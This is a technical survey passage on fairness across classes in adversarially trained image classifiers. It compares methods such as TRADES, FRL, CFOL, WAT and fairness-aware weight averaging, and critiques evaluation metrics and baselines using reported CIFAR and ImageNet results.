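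The validation set has to be large enough to rank checkpoints by their accuracy on a single class. Wei and colleagues held out 2% of each class, or 100 images per class on CIFAR-10, to decide which checkpoints to include in their fairness-aware weight averaging. At 25% accuracy, the standard error on 100 images is 4.3 points, nearly as large as the difference between epochs 108 and 110. Holding out 10% would reduce it to 1.9 points but leave fewer images for training.

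*DAFA* reports the mean over the last five epochs of three runs with different random seeds, rather than selecting a checkpoint. For its TRADES baseline on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.18 points for the average and 1.19 for the worst class. These 15 models carry less information than 15 separate runs would, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run are similar. Averaging over runs also doesn't remove the sampling error, since every model is tested on the same images.

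Using the last epochs also has a drawback, because networks often overfit late in training. In five runs of plain adversarial training by Wei and colleagues, the checkpoints with the highest sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy had 46.7% average and 20.1% worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack. The last checkpoints had 43.0% and 15.5%. A comparison at the last epoch therefore favours methods that resist overfitting, even if another method would do better with early stopping. *DAFA* limits the problem with a short schedule of 110 epochs, in which the learning rate first drops at epoch 100. Papers with longer schedules should report both the last epochs and a checkpoint chosen on validation images by the same rule for every method.

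### Why summary scores mislead

Some papers summarise the class accuracies by their variance, the mean squared difference between each class's accuracy and the average. Like the gap between the best and worst class, the variance can be lower for a less robust model. *WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023) gives an example from CIFAR-10 under the CW attack. Cost-sensitive learning, a reweighting method that Benz and colleagues tried, had a variance of 0.0027, while the paper's own method, worst-class adversarial training (WAT), had 0.0147. Yet WAT was more accurate both on average (47.6% against 41.6%) and on the weakest class (33.3% against 31.3%).

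Li and Liu proposed a score called ρ instead. It takes the relative gain in worst-class accuracy over a baseline and subtracts the relative loss in average accuracy:

$$\rho = \frac{R_{\text{worst}}^{\text{new}} - R_{\text{worst}}^{\text{base}}}{R_{\text{worst}}^{\text{base}}} - \frac{R_{\text{avg}}^{\text{base}} - R_{\text{avg}}^{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{avg}}^{\text{base}}}$$

*DAFA* prints the second term with the wrong sign, but the scores in its tables follow this formula. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, WAT raised worst-class accuracy from 21.7% to 30.1% and lowered average accuracy from 48.64% to 46.04%, which gives ρ = 0.387 − 0.053 = 0.334.

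ρ becomes unreliable when the baseline's worst-class accuracy is close to zero. On CIFAR-100 under the CW attack, a version of FRL raised worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2% and lowered the average from 24.87% to 22.39%. The relative gain is 100% and the relative loss about 10%, so ρ is 0.90, far above anything in Li and Liu's CIFAR-10 results. Yet the gain could be just one more image classified correctly in the worst class, while the model classified 248 fewer correctly overall. The same model scored −0.060 under PGD-100 and −0.105 under AutoAttack, where its worst-class accuracy did not change. A model with 2% accuracy in every class would score 0.08 against that CW baseline and count as an improvement. If the baseline's worst-class accuracy is 0%, ρ is undefined.

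The formula also weights worst-class accuracy against average accuracy at a rate set by the baseline rather than chosen deliberately. One point of worst-class accuracy counts as much as 2.2 points of average accuracy with the CIFAR-10 baseline above, and as much as 24.9 points with the CIFAR-100 baseline.

### Plotting a sweep beside a matched baseline

It is more informative to plot average against worst-class robust accuracy while varying the strength of the method. Li and Liu published the numbers for such a plot. Their setting η controls how sharply WAT shifts training weight towards classes with a high validation loss. The results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

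| Model | Average (%) | Worst class (%) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.64 | 21.7 | 0 |
| WAT, η = 0.01 | 47.65 | 22.6 | 0.021 |
| WAT, η = 0.05 | 47.05 | 28.1 | 0.262 |
| WAT, η = 0.1 | 46.04 | 30.1 | 0.334 |
| WAT, η = 0.5 | 43.98 | 31.1 | 0.337 |

The strongest setting has narrowly the best ρ, but it may not be the best choice. Going from η = 0.1 to 0.5 lowers average accuracy by 2.1 points and raises worst-class accuracy by only 1.0, which is less than one standard error. A sweep also lets researchers compare methods at the same average accuracy. With only one result per method, they can't tell whether one method is better or was just run at a stronger setting. In the same experiments, FRL's stronger version had an average of 45.94% and a worst class of 26.1%, so WAT at η = 0.1 was 4 points better on the weakest class at almost the same average.

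The baseline needs the same training schedule and extras as the new method. Weight averaging is a common extra. When *DAFA* ran Wei and colleagues' method, CFA, on CIFAR-10, CFA reached 50.78% average and 27.62% worst-class robust accuracy, compared with 48.91% and 20.42% for TRADES. But CFA includes a form of weight averaging. TRADES with ordinary weight averaging reached 50.62% and 22.16%, so weight averaging explains almost all of the gain in average accuracy and about a quarter of the gain in worst-class accuracy. Wei and colleagues included such baselines in their own paper. On CIFAR-100, where ρ exaggerates small changes, weight averaging alone gave TRADES a ρ of 0.71.

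The training schedule can matter just as much. On STL-10, *DAFA* measured a worst-class robust accuracy of 7.73% for TRADES with its own schedule and 5.13% with WAT's. The WAT model scored 6.72%, which is lower than the first baseline and higher than the second, so its ρ changes from −0.27 to 0.22. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, FRL had 80 extra epochs of training, the other two methods had two, and the TRADES baseline had none.

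Even the baseline's class weights need checking. Li and Liu raised one weak class's weight in TRADES from 0.05 to 0.15 and reported that worst-class robust accuracy grew by 23.1% while the average fell by 0.09%. With ten classes, equal weighting would give each class 0.1, so their baseline gave this class half its equal share. Raising the weight to 0.25 lowered both accuracies.

Clean accuracy belongs beside average and worst-class robust accuracy, because a method can trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy or the reverse. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reported gains of 5 to 10% in worst-class accuracy, with PGD-20 as the main attack. In *DAFA*'s tests with A³, the method had a worst-class robust accuracy of 17.8%, compared with 21.3% for TRADES, and its average robust accuracy was 3.9 points lower. However, its clean accuracy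 was 87.2%, compared with 82.0% for TRADES. TRADES gives similar results at a lower β. At β = 1 it had 87.8% clean accuracy, 43.7% average robust accuracy and 16.0% on the worst class, and at β = 3 it had 85.0%, 48.6% and 21.1%. Much of the method's apparent failure on the worst class may therefore come from a different balance between clean and robust accuracy.

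## Settings that apply to every class: radius, regularisation, model size, data and weight averaging

The training choices that apply to every class are the TRADES weight β, the training radius, network size, the data and labels, and weight averaging. A developer should tune these before trying any class-specific method, because some of them raise both average and worst-class robust accuracy, and a poorly tuned baseline makes a class-specific method look better than it is.

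### Training radius

Ma and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training at radii of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They then attacked them at 16/255 and 20/255, at least twice the usual test radius. As the training radius grew, average robust accuracy rose for every network and attack, and so did the variance between classes. They found the same trend with TRADES and on CIFAR-100. (The results for their largest network need some care. Its figures for two different attacks at two different radii are identical at three of the four training radii, which looks like a copying error.)

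A growing variance could mean that the weak classes lose robustness, or only that they gain less than the strong ones. Ma and colleagues published figures for individual classes for a ResNet-50, and the weak classes lost robustness. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step of the full radius, here 16/255. All figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average |
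|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 28.9 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 37.7 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 39.4 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 41.3 |

Accuracy on cats fell by 4.2 points while the average rose by 12.4. Ma and colleagues concluded that adversarial training sacrifices the vulnerable classes to improve the robust ones.

FGSM is a weak attack, however, and it overstates robustness most for the models in the top rows. The network trained at 4/255 averaged 28.9% under FGSM but only 3.3% under twenty-step PGD at the same test radius. If cat was still its weakest class under PGD, its accuracy on cats was at most 3.3%, compared with 12.0% under FGSM. The network trained at 16/255 averaged 23.9% under PGD, but we can't tell from the FGSM figures whether its accuracy on cats under PGD was higher or lower than the first network's.

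The same problem affects the variance. When an attack succeeds on nearly every image, all the class accuracies are close to zero and cannot differ much. Ma and colleagues' ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 had an average accuracy of 3.5% under PGD at 16/255, with a standard deviation between classes of 3.2 points. Training at 16/255 raised the average to 22.5% and the standard deviation to 11.3 points. The standard deviation more than tripled, but as a fraction of the average it fell from about 0.9 to 0.5.

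Wei and colleagues ran a test that is more useful to a developer who expects attacks at the standard radius. They trained eight CIFAR-10 models at radii from 2/255 to 16/255 and attacked all of them at 8/255 with ten-step PGD. The result depended on when they stopped training. Between epochs 101 and 120, when average robustness was at its best, the easy classes kept improving as the training radius grew, but the hard classes, especially bird, cat and deer, got worse once it passed 8/255. Between epochs 181 and 200, a larger training radius helped every class.

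Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, which is harder under a stronger training attack. The larger radius therefore prevents some of the loss of robustness late in training but does not improve the model at its peak. Average robustness was lower in the late epochs than at the peak, so a developer who can stop early has little reason to train every class at a radius above 8/255. Because easy and hard classes responded in opposite ways to a larger radius, Wei and colleagues set a separate radius for each class.

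Their theory predicts a milder effect than their experiment found. In its simplest version, the model sees two numbers for each image. The first, x₁, is +1 or −1 and usually matches the correct class, and the attacker cannot flip it. The second, x₂, follows a normal distribution whose mean lies a distance η on the correct side of zero, and the attacker can push it across. The classifier predicts the sign of wx₁ + x₂, so a larger w means more reliance on the feature that the attacker can't change. The classes differ only in how often x₁ is right, a probability written p_y for class y. Under a test attack of radius 2η, which moves the mean of x₂ to the wrong side, the robust accuracy of class y is

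$$R_y(w) = p_y\,\Phi\left(\frac{w-\eta}{\sigma}\right) + (1-p_y)\,\Phi\left(\frac{-w-\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of x₂. Training at radius ε leads to the weight

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{2(\eta-\varepsilon)}\,\ln\frac{p}{2-p}$$

with p the sum of the two classes' probabilities. The weight grows without limit as ε approaches η.

As an example, Wei and colleagues set η = 0.4, σ² = 0.6, and probabilities of 0.85 for the easy class and 0.70 for the hard one. Ordinary training (ε = 0) gives robust accuracies of about 65% and 54%, which approach 85% and 70% as the training radius approaches 0.4. The gap widens from 11 to 15 points, although the hard class gains 16 points of robustness. They proved that in this model the hard class always gains robustness as w increases, but always less than the easy class. In their real networks, the hard classes lost robustness beyond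 8/255, so the model explains a widening gap but not the loss.

### The TRADES weight β and the choice of loss

*DAFA* includes a sweep of β on a ResNet-18, tested on CIFAR-10 with A³. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| β | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8 | 74.7 | 43.7 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 85.0 | 70.6 | 48.6 | 21.1 |
| 6 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 49.8 | 21.3 |
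| 9 | 79.9 | 63.0 | 49.9 | 20.9 |

Raising β from 1 to 3 adds about 5 points to both average and worst-class robust accuracy. From 3 to 6, the average gains another 1.2 points, but the worst class gains only 0.2, well within its standard deviation of more than a point. Beyond 6, neither improves noticeably. Clean accuracy falls throughout, and between β = 1 and β = 9 the worst class loses 11.7 points, compared with 7.8 for the average.

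The usual choice of β = 6 therefore suits someone who cares only about average robustness. A developer who also needs clean accuracy, especially on the weakest class, might prefer β = 3, which gives 4.9 points more clean accuracy on that class with almost the same robustness.

Wei and colleagues found the same pattern class by class when they varied β from 1 to 8. A larger β made the easy classes more robust with little loss of clean accuracy, while the hard classes lost a lot of clean accuracy and gained little robustness. Their two-number model predicts this, because the clean accuracy of the hard class peaks at a smaller w than that of the easy class.

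The loss also matters. In *DAFA*'s tests, TRADES at β = 6 had higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training, which reached 48.7% on average and 18.3% on the worst class. The gains were 1.2 and 3.0 points. Clean accuracy with TRADES was 2.6 points lower on average but 1.2 points higher on the worst class. Wei and colleagues also found TRADES ahead on both robust measures, by about 1.6 points each under AutoAttack. They also tested FAT, which adjusts the strength of the attack for each training image. FAT had higher clean accuracy than the other two methods but didn't protect the weakest class, with robust accuracy of only 45.7% on average and 17.2% on the worst class.

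### Network size

A larger network reliably raises average robust accuracy, but the evidence conflicts on whether it helps the weakest class. Both comparisons below use TRADES on CIFAR-10. *DAFA* measured robustness with A³, while Li and Liu used AutoAttack, but the two usually give nearly the same result.

| Source | Network | Average (%) | Worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAFA* | ResNet-18 | 49.8 | 21.3 |
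| *DAFA* | WideResNet-28 | 54.0 | 26.2 |
| Li and Liu | ResNet-18 | 48.6 | 21.7 |
| Li and Liu | WideResNet-34-10 | 51.2 | 20.9 |

The *DAFA* result deserves more weight because it averages 15 models per row, and its gain of 4.9 points on the worst class is several times the standard deviation of about one point. Li and Liu give a single figure for each network, with no measure of spread. Their drop of 0.8 points is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.3 points on 1,000 test images, and that error excludes variation between runs and epochs. The drop is weak evidence that a larger network harms the weakest class, but it suggests that a gain as large as *DAFA*'s isn't guaranteed.

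Li and Liu's large TRADES network also did worse on its weakest class than the smaller one under the other two attacks they tried, by 1.9 points under PGD-100 and 1.3 under the CW attack. But these attacks test the same two networks on the same images, so they add little independent evidence. The larger network may have overfitted, since it can fit its training images more closely. Or the checkpoint may have been an unlucky one, since worst-class accuracy can change a lot from one epoch to the next.

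The larger network did help when Li and Liu used methods that give weak classes more weight. They tested two versions of FRL, cost-sensitive learning and their own method, WAT. Under AutoAttack, all four gained between 2.3 and 3.1 points on average and between 0.2 and 2.5 points on the worst class. WAT on the large network reached 49.1% average and 30.7% worst-class robust accuracy, compared with 48.6% and 21.7% for plain TRADES on the small network. So a developer who can train a larger network may be able to make up for the average robustness that a class-specific method loses, and improve on the original model on both measures.

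### Weight averaging

During training, the network's parameters keep moving, and the accuracy of the weakest class moves with them. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the parameters, θ̄, and updates it at regular intervals:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

Here θ is the current set of parameters and α is the decay rate. The developer trains θ as usual and deploys the average, θ̄. Wei and colleagues began averaging at epoch 50, with α = 0.85. If the update happens once per epoch, the newest parameters make up 15% of the average, and those from the latest ten epochs make up about 80%.

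Weight averaging raised both average and worst-class robust accuracy in every comparison below. Each cell gives the two in percent, average first. The first three rows, from Wei and colleagues, are means of five runs at the checkpoint with the highest sum of the two accuracies. The last three come from *DAFA*, which used late checkpoints.

| Training | Images | Without averaging | With averaging |
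|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46.7 / 20.1 | 49.6 / 21.3 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 48.3 / 21.7 | 49.7 / 24.2 |
| FAT | CIFAR-10 | 45.7 / 17.2 | 48.6 / 18.3 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 48.9 / 20.4 | 50.6 / 22.2 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-100 | 24.7 / 1.1 | 26.8 / 1.7 |
| TRADES | STL-10 | 28.4 / 5.5 | 31.8 / 7.0 |

Some of the worst-class gains from weight averaging are too small to be convincing on their own. On CIFAR-100, for example, the gain is less than one test image. But weight averaging is still the safest setting in this section because the gains are consistent across three losses and three sets of images.

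It lowered clean accuracy on the worst class. At Wei and colleagues' best checkpoints, the drop was 2.3 points with plain adversarial training and 2.8 with TRADES. In *DAFA*'s CIFAR-10 test, the drop was only 0.3 points.

Averaging also makes results steadier. In that *DAFA* test, the standard deviation of worst-class robust accuracy dropped from 1.69 to 0.41 points, which makes methods easier to compare. Much of the fluctuation plausibly comes from boundaries between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, shifting back and forth. Each shift helps one class and hurts the other, so average accuracy barely changes. Averaging over many epochs would place the boundary somewhere in the middle.

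### Leaving out checkpoints with a poor weakest class

Ordinary weight averaging includes every checkpoint, even one that does very badly on cats. Wei and colleagues' alternative, fairness-aware weight averaging (FAWA), leaves those out. It works as follows:

1. Before training, set aside 2% of the training images in each class as a validation set. On CIFAR-10 this is 100 images per class.
2. Train for one epoch on the remaining 98%.
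3. Attack the validation images and find the lowest robust accuracy of any class.
4. If it is at least a threshold δ, which Wei and colleagues set to 20%, add the current parameters to the average. Otherwise leave the average as it was.
5. Repeat the last three steps until training ends, then use the averaged parameters as the final model.

FAWA adds little computation, since attacking 1,000 validation images takes far less time than an epoch of adversarial training on 49,000. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, its worst-class accuracy was higher than that of ordinary averaging by 1.8 points with plain adversarial training (23.1% against 21.3%), 0.9 with TRADES and 1.6 with FAT. Average accuracy was 0.1 to 0.3 points lower. Worst-class accuracy changed by less than 1 point between neighbouring epochs, compared with changes of up to nearly 10 points without averaging.

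The filter is rough because it measures each class's accuracy on 100 images. A checkpoint whose weakest class has a true robust accuracy of 17% will still reach the 20% threshold about a quarter of the time, and one at 22% will fail about as often. FAWA therefore removes very bad checkpoints but can't pick out the best ones, which may be why its gains are modest.

The threshold also has to suit the dataset. On CIFAR-100, where the weakest class has a robust accuracy of 1% or 2%, no checkpoint would pass a 20% threshold, so the averaged model would never move from its random starting point. Two per cent of each CIFAR-100 class is also only ten images.

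*DAFA* tests FAWA on three datasets, combined with Wei and colleagues' class-specific settings. On CIFAR-10, replacing ordinary averaging with FAWA raised worst-class robust accuracy from 23.2% to 27.6% and lowered the average by 0.2 points. On STL-10, it changed neither number by more than 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100, the worst class went from 1.5% to 1.7%, which is within the noise, while the average fell from 26.5% to 23.5%. Outside CIFAR-10, ordinary averaging looks like the better default.

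### Extra data and extra labels

Adding training images is among the most effective ways to raise average robustness. If no more real photographs are available, a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, can generate artificial ones. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) does this for CIFAR-10. The model generates images for a given class, so nobody has to label them afterwards, and a scoring step keeps the top 20% for each class. With a million generated images, each epoch still uses 50,000 pictures (15,000 real and 35,000 generated), so training takes no longer than before. Repeated runs of one configuration gave 91.1% clean accuracy and 63.4% average robust accuracy, with little variation.

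*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a second use for the diffusion model. During training, it aligns the classifier's internal features with those of the diffusion model. Combining the two uses raised robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and their benefits were complementary.

An average doesn't show how much each class contributes to such a gain. More images ought to help the weak classes, because more examples of cats and dogs give a network more chances to learn features that separate them reliably. But generated images could help least where classes look alike, if the generator blurs the difference between them. Comparing the robust accuracy of each class in models trained with and without the extra images would settle the question.

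Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, changed the labels and left the set of images alone. Their method, label augmentation, gives the network extra outputs for the transformations that an image may have undergone. The label of a transformed image puts 97% of its weight on the correct class and 3% on the transformation:

$$\tilde y = \left[(1-\delta)\,y,\; \delta z\right], \qquad \delta = 0.03$$

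In this formula, y is the correct class, z is the transformation, and δ is a weight, not a perturbation. The network is meant to keep the two kinds of information separate. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for ten epochs with adversarial training at radius 0.03, with and without the extra labels, and tested both versions with forty-step PGD at the same radius.

Average robust accuracy rose from 29.7% to 67.3%, and clean accuracy from 67.8% to 73.3%. The standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes hardly changed, falling from 15.8 to 15.3 points, a relative reduction of 2.8%. The 5.73% reduction given in the paper's abstract is for clean images. Neither figure measures worst-class accuracy, but when the average rises by 38 points and the spread stays nearly the same, most weak classes would normally improve too.

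The gain is so large that it needs a stronger test. The 30 ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* had an average clean accuracy of 73.1% and an average robust accuracy of 46.7% under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255 (about 0.016), and the best reached about 64%. Amerehi and Healy's model apparently beat all of them at nearly twice that radius, and its accuracy fell only 6 points under attack. Ordinary PGD can greatly overestimate robustness, so the method should be tested with AutoAttack or an attack tailored to the extra outputs before anyone relies on it.

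### Why more robust models can have wider gaps

Shah and colleagues' GF-Score audit provides some evidence on how larger networks and extra data affect individual classes. It covers 22 public models from RobustBench, 17 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. Each image's margin is the model's confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in the most likely wrong class, or zero if the difference is negative. Multiplied by √(π/2), or about 1.25, the margin is a lower bound on the ℓ2 change that an attacker needs to alter the prediction. The score for a class is the average over its images.

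Cat had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dog had the lowest in the other four. Automobile had the highest score in ten. The models were trained with many methods, so Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to the images rather than to any one method.

Extra data seemed to help in the audit. The three CIFAR-10 models labelled as using it had the three highest worst-class scores, between 0.28 and 0.34. The closest comparison is between two WideResNets from the same research group. The one with extra data had a higher average (0.526 against 0.483), a higher worst-class score (0.335 against 0.242) and a smaller gap between its best and worst classes (0.319 against 0.385). Network size also seemed to help. Another group's ResNet-18 and two progressively larger WideResNets had worst-class scores of 0.121, 0.144 and 0.166, although the gap was wider in both WideResNets than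 in the ResNet-18.

Shah and colleagues describe the wider gaps of the more robust models as a tension between robustness and fairness. But a gap also widens when the best and worst classes both improve and the best gains more, as in the earlier comparison of TRADES with plain adversarial training. In the audit, the five CIFAR-10 models with the narrowest gaps also had the five lowest worst-class scores. The model with the narrowest gap, 0.111, had a worst-class score of 0.047, while the model with the widest, 0.435, had a worst-class score of 0.218. Choosing the model with the narrowest gap would therefore leave the weakest class with less than a quarter of the safety margin.

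Part of this pattern comes from the scale of the score. A model with low confidence in every prediction gets small margins in every class, and so a small gap between classes. In both of the models just mentioned, the weakest class scored about 45% of the model's average, so the relative gap was about the same. Shah and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, and it was lower for the model with the wide gap (0.142 compared with 0.194).

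The ImageNet models follow the same pattern, but their worst-class scores are much lower. Of the five models, the one with the widest gap had the highest worst-class score, at only 0.009, and the two with the narrowest gaps scored 0.000.

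## Giving weak classes more weight in the loss

Plain adversarial training averages the loss over all training images, so on a balanced dataset each of the K classes has a weight of 1/K. The most direct way to help a weak class is to raise its weight:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{c=1}^{K} w_c\,L_c(\theta), \qquad \sum_{c=1}^{K} w_c = 1$$

where L_c is the average loss on attacked images of class c. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose the weights and how often they change them.

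The weights determine how many extra errors on one class are acceptable in return for one fewer error on another. In the earlier example with one threshold, suppose the developer counts every error on the hard class twice. The best threshold is then −0.5. Moving it further would misclassify more than two additional easy images for every additional hard image classified correctly. If hard errors count 1.2 times, the best threshold is about −0.2. A larger weight therefore lowers the average more, because it allows more errors on easy images for each hard image corrected. A real network can do better than this if the extra weight leads it to learn more reliable features for the weak class.

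### Cost-sensitive learning

Benz, Zhang and colleagues, in *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, treated weak classes like the rare classes of an unbalanced dataset, where developers often charge more for some errors than for others. Their version of this cost-sensitive learning adjusts the weights during training:

1. Set aside a small part of the training images for validation, and give every class a weight of 1.
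2. Multiply the loss of each class in the batch by its weight, and update the network.
3. On validation images, subtract the average accuracy from each class's accuracy. Add a tenth of the difference to a running total for that class.
4. If the total is negative, raise the class's weight by 0.1%. If it is positive, lower the weight by 0.1%.
5. Go back to step 2.

(The printed formula for step 4 has the opposite sign, which would take weight away from weak classes. The accompanying text describes the rule as above.)

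Under this rule, each update changes a class's weight by 0.1%, whether the class is one point below average or thirty, and a thousand increases multiply the weight by 2.7. A class that spent a long time below average also keeps gaining weight after it has caught up, until its later surplus cancels the earlier deficit. Because the weights depend only on differences from the average, a strong class keeps losing weight while it is above average.

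On CIFAR-10, the worst class's gains came with large drops in average robustness. With a small network, ResNet56, worst-class robust accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 16.3% to 27.0%, but the average fell from 47.8% to 39.2%. If the same class was weakest before and after, the other nine lost an average of nearly 11 points each. With a WideResNet-28-10, the worst class gained only 3.4 points and the average fell by 9.5. Li and Liu trained a ResNet-18 with cost-sensitive learning and tested it with AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was 40.3% on average and 29.2% for the worst class, compared with 48.6% and 21.7% for TRADES, so the average was 1.1 points lower for each point the worst class gained.

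### FRL: weights and radii that respond to a limit

Xu and colleagues also aimed for equal accuracy, but their method, fair robust learning (FRL), allows small differences between classes. Like TRADES, it separates clean error from boundary error, the share of images the model gets wrong only under attack. For each class, neither error may exceed its average over all classes by more than a tolerance t, set to 5 or 7 percentage points.

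Training starts from a model that is already robust. After each round, the developer measures both errors for every class on 300 validation images per class. Each class has one multiplier for clean error and one for boundary error, both starting at zero, and each multiplier u_c changes according to

$$u_c \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; u_c + \alpha\,(E_c - \bar{E} - t)\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

where E_c is the class's error of that type and Ē the average. The multiplier adds weight to that error in the next round of training. In Xu and colleagues' plain adversarially trained model, for example, the class with the highest boundary error was 15 points above average. With t at 5 points, its multiplier would grow by 0.005 per round, and by 0.2 over 40 rounds if the gap stayed the same. Since each class starts with a weight of 0.1, this would nearly triple the weight on its boundary error.

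Xu and colleagues increased the weight on the boundary error for the deer class alone, to as much as 4.5 times that of other classes. The boundary error for deer fell, but the clean error rose, so robust accuracy gained little. This is likely because FRL trains the boundary error with the second term of TRADES, which doesn't use the correct label. The network can reduce that term by predicting the same wrong class for an image before and after the attack.

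Training deer with a larger perturbation radius, up to 2.5 times the usual one, lowered the boundary error without raising the clean error. FRL's second version therefore adjusts the radius of each class instead of the weight on its boundary error:

$$\varepsilon_c \leftarrow \varepsilon_c\,\exp\left(\alpha\,(E_c - \bar{E} - t)\right)$$

with a cap of 16/255. Here E is the boundary error. (The formula in the paper leaves out Ē. Taken literally, it would enlarge the radius of nearly every class, because boundary errors on CIFAR-10 average about 40%.) A third version adjusts both weights and radii.

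The results below are for CIFAR-10 under PGD, with a tolerance of 5 points. Xu and colleagues reported error rates, which are converted here to accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.5 | 66.2 | 43.6 | 17.3 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.4 | 60.9 | 50.7 | 22.4 |
| FRL, weights | 84.0 | 77.5 | 42.4 | 26.7 |
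| FRL, radii | 83.1 | 75.1 | 48.1 | 24.5 |
| FRL, both | 83.0 | 73.2 | 47.3 | 30.5 |

The combined version improves both average and worst-class robust accuracy over plain adversarial training. But it also trains for many extra epochs, with a loss like that of TRADES and larger radii, so TRADES at β = 6 is the fairer baseline. Compared with that model, FRL's average robust accuracy is 3.4 points lower, but its worst-class robust accuracy is 8.1 points higher. Its clean accuracy is also higher, especially on the worst class.

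On the street-number dataset SVHN, the combined version raised average robust accuracy from 53.6% with plain adversarial training to 56.1%, and worst-class robust accuracy from 26.3% to 36.0%. In Li and Liu's AutoAttack tests on CIFAR-10, however, adding the radii to the weights made little difference. Average accuracy went from 46.1% to 45.9%, and worst-class accuracy from 25.4% to 26.1%.

### CFOL: drawing hard classes more often

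A developer who cares about the weakest class has no reason to want the other classes to be equal. Minimising the largest class loss is a more direct goal:

$$\min_\theta \max_{c}\, L_c(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{p}\, \sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c\, L_c(\theta)$$

On the right, p is a set of class probabilities. The two sides are equal because the largest weighted average puts all its weight on the class with the highest loss. This form makes training a game between the network, which lowers the loss, and an opponent, which chooses the class weights p.

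In CFOL, Pethick and colleagues let the opponent choose how often to draw each class. They used a bandit algorithm, a type of rule for repeated choices in which the player learns only the result of the option it picked. Here that avoids measuring the loss of every class at every step. CFOL works as follows:

1. Draw a class y from the current probabilities p, then a random training image of that class.
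2. Attack the image with PGD and update the network on the result.
3. Divide the loss ℓ on that image by the probability of drawing its class, and add the result to the class's score: $s_y \leftarrow s_y + \eta\,\ell / p_y$.
4. Turn the scores into new probabilities, mixed with uniform sampling:

$$q_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad p_c = \frac{\gamma}{K} + (1-\gamma)\,q_c$$

The division in step 3 corrects for unequal sampling. A class drawn 5% of the time has each of its losses multiplied by 20, so its score grows on average as if the algorithm had measured it every time. The uniform part ensures that every class keeps being sampled. With ten classes and γ = 0.5, each class makes up between 5% and 55% of the draws.

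The minus sign in step 3 of the paper should be a plus. A minus would make the opponent avoid hard classes, but the convergence proof treats losses as rewards for the opponent, and the hardest classes were drawn most often in the reported training run.

In the main CIFAR-10 comparison under PGD, CFOL raised worst-class robust accuracy by 8.5 points and lowered the average by 1.2. Clean accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.1% on average and from 63.3% to 68.3% for the worst class. Over three runs, average clean accuracy was about 83% for both methods, but worst-class clean accuracy still rose from 57.5% to 68.4%. Under AutoAttack, worst-class robust accuracy rose from 12.6% to 20.7%, while the average fell from 46.4% to 44.4%. Pethick and colleagues also found gains with an older architecture, VGG-16, and at a radius of 12/255.

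Some of the gain under PGD could come from choosing a different checkpoint. Pethick and colleagues normally kept the checkpoint with the best average robust accuracy on held-out images. When they instead kept the one with the best worst-class accuracy, plain adversarial training, which uses no class weights, reached 49.1% average and 28.6% worst-class accuracy. CFOL reached 49.4% and 32.6% under the same rule. Its advantage on the worst class therefore shrank from 8.5 points to 4.0, but its average was no longer lower.

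Training twice, and sampling weak classes more often at fixed rates the second time, didn't clearly help the worst class. But this was a weak test of fixed weights, because the formula for the sampling rates turns accuracies between 0 and 1 into probabilities without any scaling, so the rates barely differ between classes. At γ = 0.5, a class with 23.5% robust accuracy would make up about 11.5% of the draws, compared with 10% under uniform sampling.

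CFOL has a convergence guarantee, but it is of little use for CIFAR-10. Suppose the network makes at most C errors on attacked images in T steps, whichever classes the opponent picks. Then, with high probability, the worst-class training error, averaged over a random sample of the models from those steps, is at most 6C/T plus terms that shrink as T and the number of sampled models grow. This bound is below 100% only if the network's error rate stays under one in six even when the opponent always picks the weakest class, but robust networks on CIFAR-10 misclassify about half of the attacked test images.

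### WAT: reweighting from validation loss

Li and Liu play the same game with a different rule. Their method, WAT, measures the TRADES loss of every class once per epoch, on 300 validation images per class for CIFAR-10. It also includes the average loss as an extra player, numbered 0. The weights for the next epoch are

$$w_k^{t+1} = \frac{\exp\left(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t} L_k^{\text{val}}(\theta^i)\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}\exp\left(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t} L_j^{\text{val}}(\theta^i)\right)}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, K$$

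and the network then trains on the sum of the K + 1 losses, each multiplied by its weight. Class c receives its own weight plus a share of the average's weight, w_c + w_0/K in total. With ten classes, all eleven weights start at 1/11, so each class has exactly 0.1.

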